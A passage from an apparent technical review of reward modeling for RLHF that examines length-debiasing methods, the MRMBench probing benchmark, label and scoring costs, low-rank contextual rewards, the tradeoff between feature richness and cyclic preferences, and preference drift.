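In one version, the longer response won 80% of the time. Ordinary training quickly produced a prompt-free preference for longer responses, while the new method kept the prompt-free differences close to zero. The new method also raised the average score on RewardBench from 50.6 to 55.8.

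For the other version, they copied half of the pairs, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the labels. A model that used the prompt well could learn from both the original pairs and these reversal pairs. Under ordinary training, adding the reversal pairs lowered the RewardBench average from 52.0 to 46.4. The new method brought it back to about 51, largely by giving priority to the original pairs, but RewardBench doesn't show whether the model learned to follow the length instructions.

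Using 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised an 8B Llama model's RewardBench average from 72 to 82. *RRM* (2024), an earlier method, reached 77 by adding constructed pairs to the data to separate the contextual signal from artifacts such as length. However, the baseline of 72 is low compared with the 84.7 averaged on the same four categories by the 8B Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's features, though that model was trained differently.

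Mao and colleagues then used reward models trained on SHP to choose data for direct preference optimization. The resulting policies had length-controlled win rates of 30.5% with the ordinary reward model, 39.5% with the older method, *RRM*, and 40.6% with the new method. *RRM* therefore provided most of the improvement.

The split assumes that the two parts add up, which may not be true. For this reason, Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a reward by itself. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a decoder to recover a representation of the prompt's intent from the response, and use its error to regularize the reward model. Their decoder picked the shorter, less sycophantic response 87.7% of the time. However, a response could do well by repeating the question.

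### Checking which attributes the model represents

A gate that raises the weight of correctness is useful only if the model can recognise correct responses. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench to test how well reward models can distinguish responses on six dimensions. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. They train a linear classifier on the frozen reward model's internal state for each dimension. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per dimension, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version has three.

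The table shows accuracy on the easy version for a language model without reward training and for two reward models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPM, Llama 3.1 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
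| Average | 75.2 | 79.6 | 74.4 |

Most of the information the classifiers detect was already present before reward training. GPM scores 4.4 points higher than the ordinary language model on average, and its largest lead is on harmlessness. RM-Gemma-2B performs close to chance on harmlessness, so a gate that gave safety more weight would have little useful signal to amplify.

Some of the scores look suspicious, because five reward models of different sizes score exactly 90.9 on complexity and three score exactly 82.2 on verbosity. We would see this if their classifiers gave nearly every response the more common label. Huo and colleagues say they balanced the labels, but a developer should still compare each score with the accuracy of always giving the same label.

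A high MRMBench score on a dimension such as verbosity doesn't mean that the reward depends on that dimension. The final layer computes the reward from one direction in the internal state, and information about verbosity may lie in another. MRMBench also doesn't test whether a dimension's importance changes with the prompt.

Huo and colleagues report a strong correlation between MRMBench scores and the quality of the policies trained on the reward models. They also propose measuring how close the reward model's internal representation of a new response is to clusters of responses with known labels for a given dimension, and they take closeness as a sign that the reward relies on that dimension. Using this method in alignment improved the win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points. But closeness only shows which responses the new one resembles. A developer can test what determines the reward by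 changing one quality of a response and measuring how much the reward changes.

### Labels, parameters and scoring time

Labels are often the largest added cost. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses. An ordinary reward model needs 10,000 comparisons. Rating both responses in each pair on five attributes takes 100,000 ratings, and the developer still needs comparisons to fit a gate. Judging every pair under two written contexts takes 20,000 comparisons, plus the work of writing the contexts. AI raters make all of this cheaper, but the reward model learns their errors.

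The additional parameters are a minor burden by comparison. A gate like ArmoRM's, which takes 4,096 numbers as input, has about 6.3 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the number in an 8B model.

Scoring costs depend on whether the model assesses responses separately or in pairs.

| Design | Evaluations for K responses | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, gated attributes or GPM | K | 8 | 64 |
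| One score, averaged over four possible contexts | 4K | 32 | 256 |
| Rubric with eight criteria, checked separately | 8K | 64 | 512 |
| Model that reads two responses together | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |
| The same, with each pair in both orders | K(K − 1) | 56 | 4,032 |

GPM also calculates a score for every pair, but each score takes only a few multiplications once it has the vectors. A model that reads two responses together has to process a longer text for every pair. To find only the best response, a knockout tournament reduces the number of comparisons to K − 1, but if preferences are cyclic, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

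The cost in labels falls if contexts change preferences in only a few ways. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study a reward of the form

r(z, x, y) = zᵀ Θ φ(x, y)

The vector z describes the context, φ contains features of the prompt and response, and the matrix Θ has a weight for each pairing of a feature in z with a feature in φ. In their work, z describes a person, for instance by age and education, but it could equally describe the purpose of a request. With 50 features in z and 4,096 in φ, Θ has 204,800 entries.

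Lee and colleagues assume that Θ has a low rank q, which reduces the number of parameters to about (50 + 4,096) × q, or 12,438 when q is 3. The weights on the response features must then always be a mixture of the same three patterns, one of which might favour simple explanations and another detail. Their bound on how far the policy falls short of the best achievable reward scales with the square root of the ratio of parameters to labels, so reaching the same bound here requires about a sixteenth as many labels as it would without the low-rank assumption.

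If some contexts need a fourth pattern, a rank-3 model will get them wrong however much data it is trained on. ArmoRM has a similar limit. Its attribute scores are linear in the model's features, so its gate can only mix 19 fixed patterns, though each is fitted to ratings of a named attribute.

In simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of varied preferences, Lee and colleagues' method came closer to the best achievable reward than the alternatives. Its advantage was largest when the true rank was low and there were many features. To account for uncertainty, they use a pessimistic estimate of the reward to choose responses.

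### When finer features expose disagreement

A low-rank model limits how contexts can affect the reward. The features of the responses matter too, because a reward model can't give different scores to responses it represents identically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens when richer features distinguish more responses.

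Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another. The reward depends on the responses only through their features φ, so let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs with the same features. The excess loss, which is the loss above that of a model that knows p exactly, then splits into two terms:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r₁ − r₂))

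In this formula, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses, and KL measures how far the second probability is from the first. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second term is the agreement cost, which remains if no set of scores can reproduce the averaged preferences.

Suppose people ask for an explanation of compound interest. Response A has a worked example, B has a formula, and C has both. The people asking have different purposes, and their pooled preferences form a cycle. The coarse model detects only whether a response has an example, so it gives A and C the same score. The fine model also detects whether there is a formula.

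| | Actual preference | Coarse model | Fine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| B over C | 65% | 45% | 50% |
| C over A | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Embedding loss | | 0.057 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | | 0 | 0.047 |

The coarse model has no agreement cost because merging A and C hides the cycle. The fine model can distinguish all three responses, but no three scores fit the preferences among them. It eliminates the embedding loss, yet the total falls only from 0.057 to 0.047. In the paper's example, where each preference probability in the cycle is two-thirds, the total doesn't fall.

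Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p_φ, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). C is the weighted share of sets of three responses that form a cycle in which every preference is at least ½ + δ, with smaller weights for cycles that contain a very one-sided preference.

The bound assumes that each annotator has a fixed utility for every response and makes logistic errors, so cycles arise only from pooling annotators. It also assumes that the pooled probabilities p are known exactly and that the reward can't predict a more one-sided preference than p_φ for any pair. Comparing feature sets also requires each richer set to keep every distinction the previous one made.

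Under these assumptions, e can only fall as the features become richer. Dong and colleagues don't prove that C rises, only that a lower bound on it does:

C ≥ C* − 3e/δ²

where C* refers to cycles in the true preferences p, with every preference at least ½ + 2δ. This inequality says little unless the features are already excellent. No annotator's ranking can satisfy more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and δ can't exceed 1/12. Since C* is at most ¼, the right side is positive only if the typical error √e is below about 2.4 percentage points. (An appendix extends the result to direct preference optimization, with 8e in place of 2e, but the inequality behind that term only supports 2e.)

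With richer features that keep all the old distinctions, a reward model can assign the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable loss never rises if we drop the restriction on one-sided predictions. The agreement cost can rise, but by no more than the embedding loss falls. These two terms therefore trade off less evenly than the paper's title suggests.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments with simulated annotators and three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of answers in MT-Bench. They grouped items by their features and fitted one score to each group. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Adding features can't worsen the best possible fit, so the rise in the total beyond that number must have another cause, such as incomplete optimization. In the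 tests of direct preference optimization, the policy was fixed in advance, so its scores weren't the best fit for each set of features. Rich features can also lead to overfitting when data is limited, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether repeated training would find a good set of features by itself. In their model, each round makes high-reward responses more common and then refits the features and the reward. Neither source of error is guaranteed to shrink, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose. Ordinary RLHF may behave differently, because their update has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model.

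Adding the user's purpose to the input resolves the conflict in the compound interest example, as it does in the earlier cycles caused by pooling different purposes. More detail about the responses only reveals the conflict.

### Changes over time and the effect of other options

A trained reward r(x, y) is fixed, but preferences may change. Suppose 80% of people prefer bulleted answers to a certain kind of request during the first half of a labeling project, and only 40% do during the second half. Pooling the labels gives 60%, so the reward model favours bullets even though most people now prefer prose. More labels from the same period would make this average more precise, but it would still be outdated.

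A developer can check for such changes by having the same kind of labelers judge a fixed set of pairs every few months. If verdicts change more often over those months than they do over a few days, this suggests that preferences have drifted. The pairs need to stay the same because a new mix of users and prompts could otherwise look like a change in taste. Adding the date to the reward model's input helps separate old preferences from recent ones, but it can't predict what people will want next year.

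Preferences can also depend on which other responses people see. The Plackett-Luce model rules this out, because the odds of choosing A over B are always e^(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is on the list. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer A and a long answer B. If we add C, which is almost identical to B, people who prefer the short answer will still choose A, while the rest will split between B and C, so the shares become ½, ¼ and ¼. To fit these shares, the model has to set r(A) − r(B) to log 2, which predicts that A would win 67% of direct comparisons with B instead of 50%.

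Nobody's opinion changes in that example, but a third option can also affect how people judge the first two. A medium-length answer may seem concise beside an essay and wordy beside a single sentence. A pairwise score such as GPM's doesn't solve this, because it depends only on the two responses it compares. The developer can test for the effect by showing the same two responses with and without a third, and checking whether their order changes more often than when labelers repeat the same task. The result matters most for data like InstructGPT's, where labelers ranked up to nine responses at once, because a chatbot's user usually sees only one.
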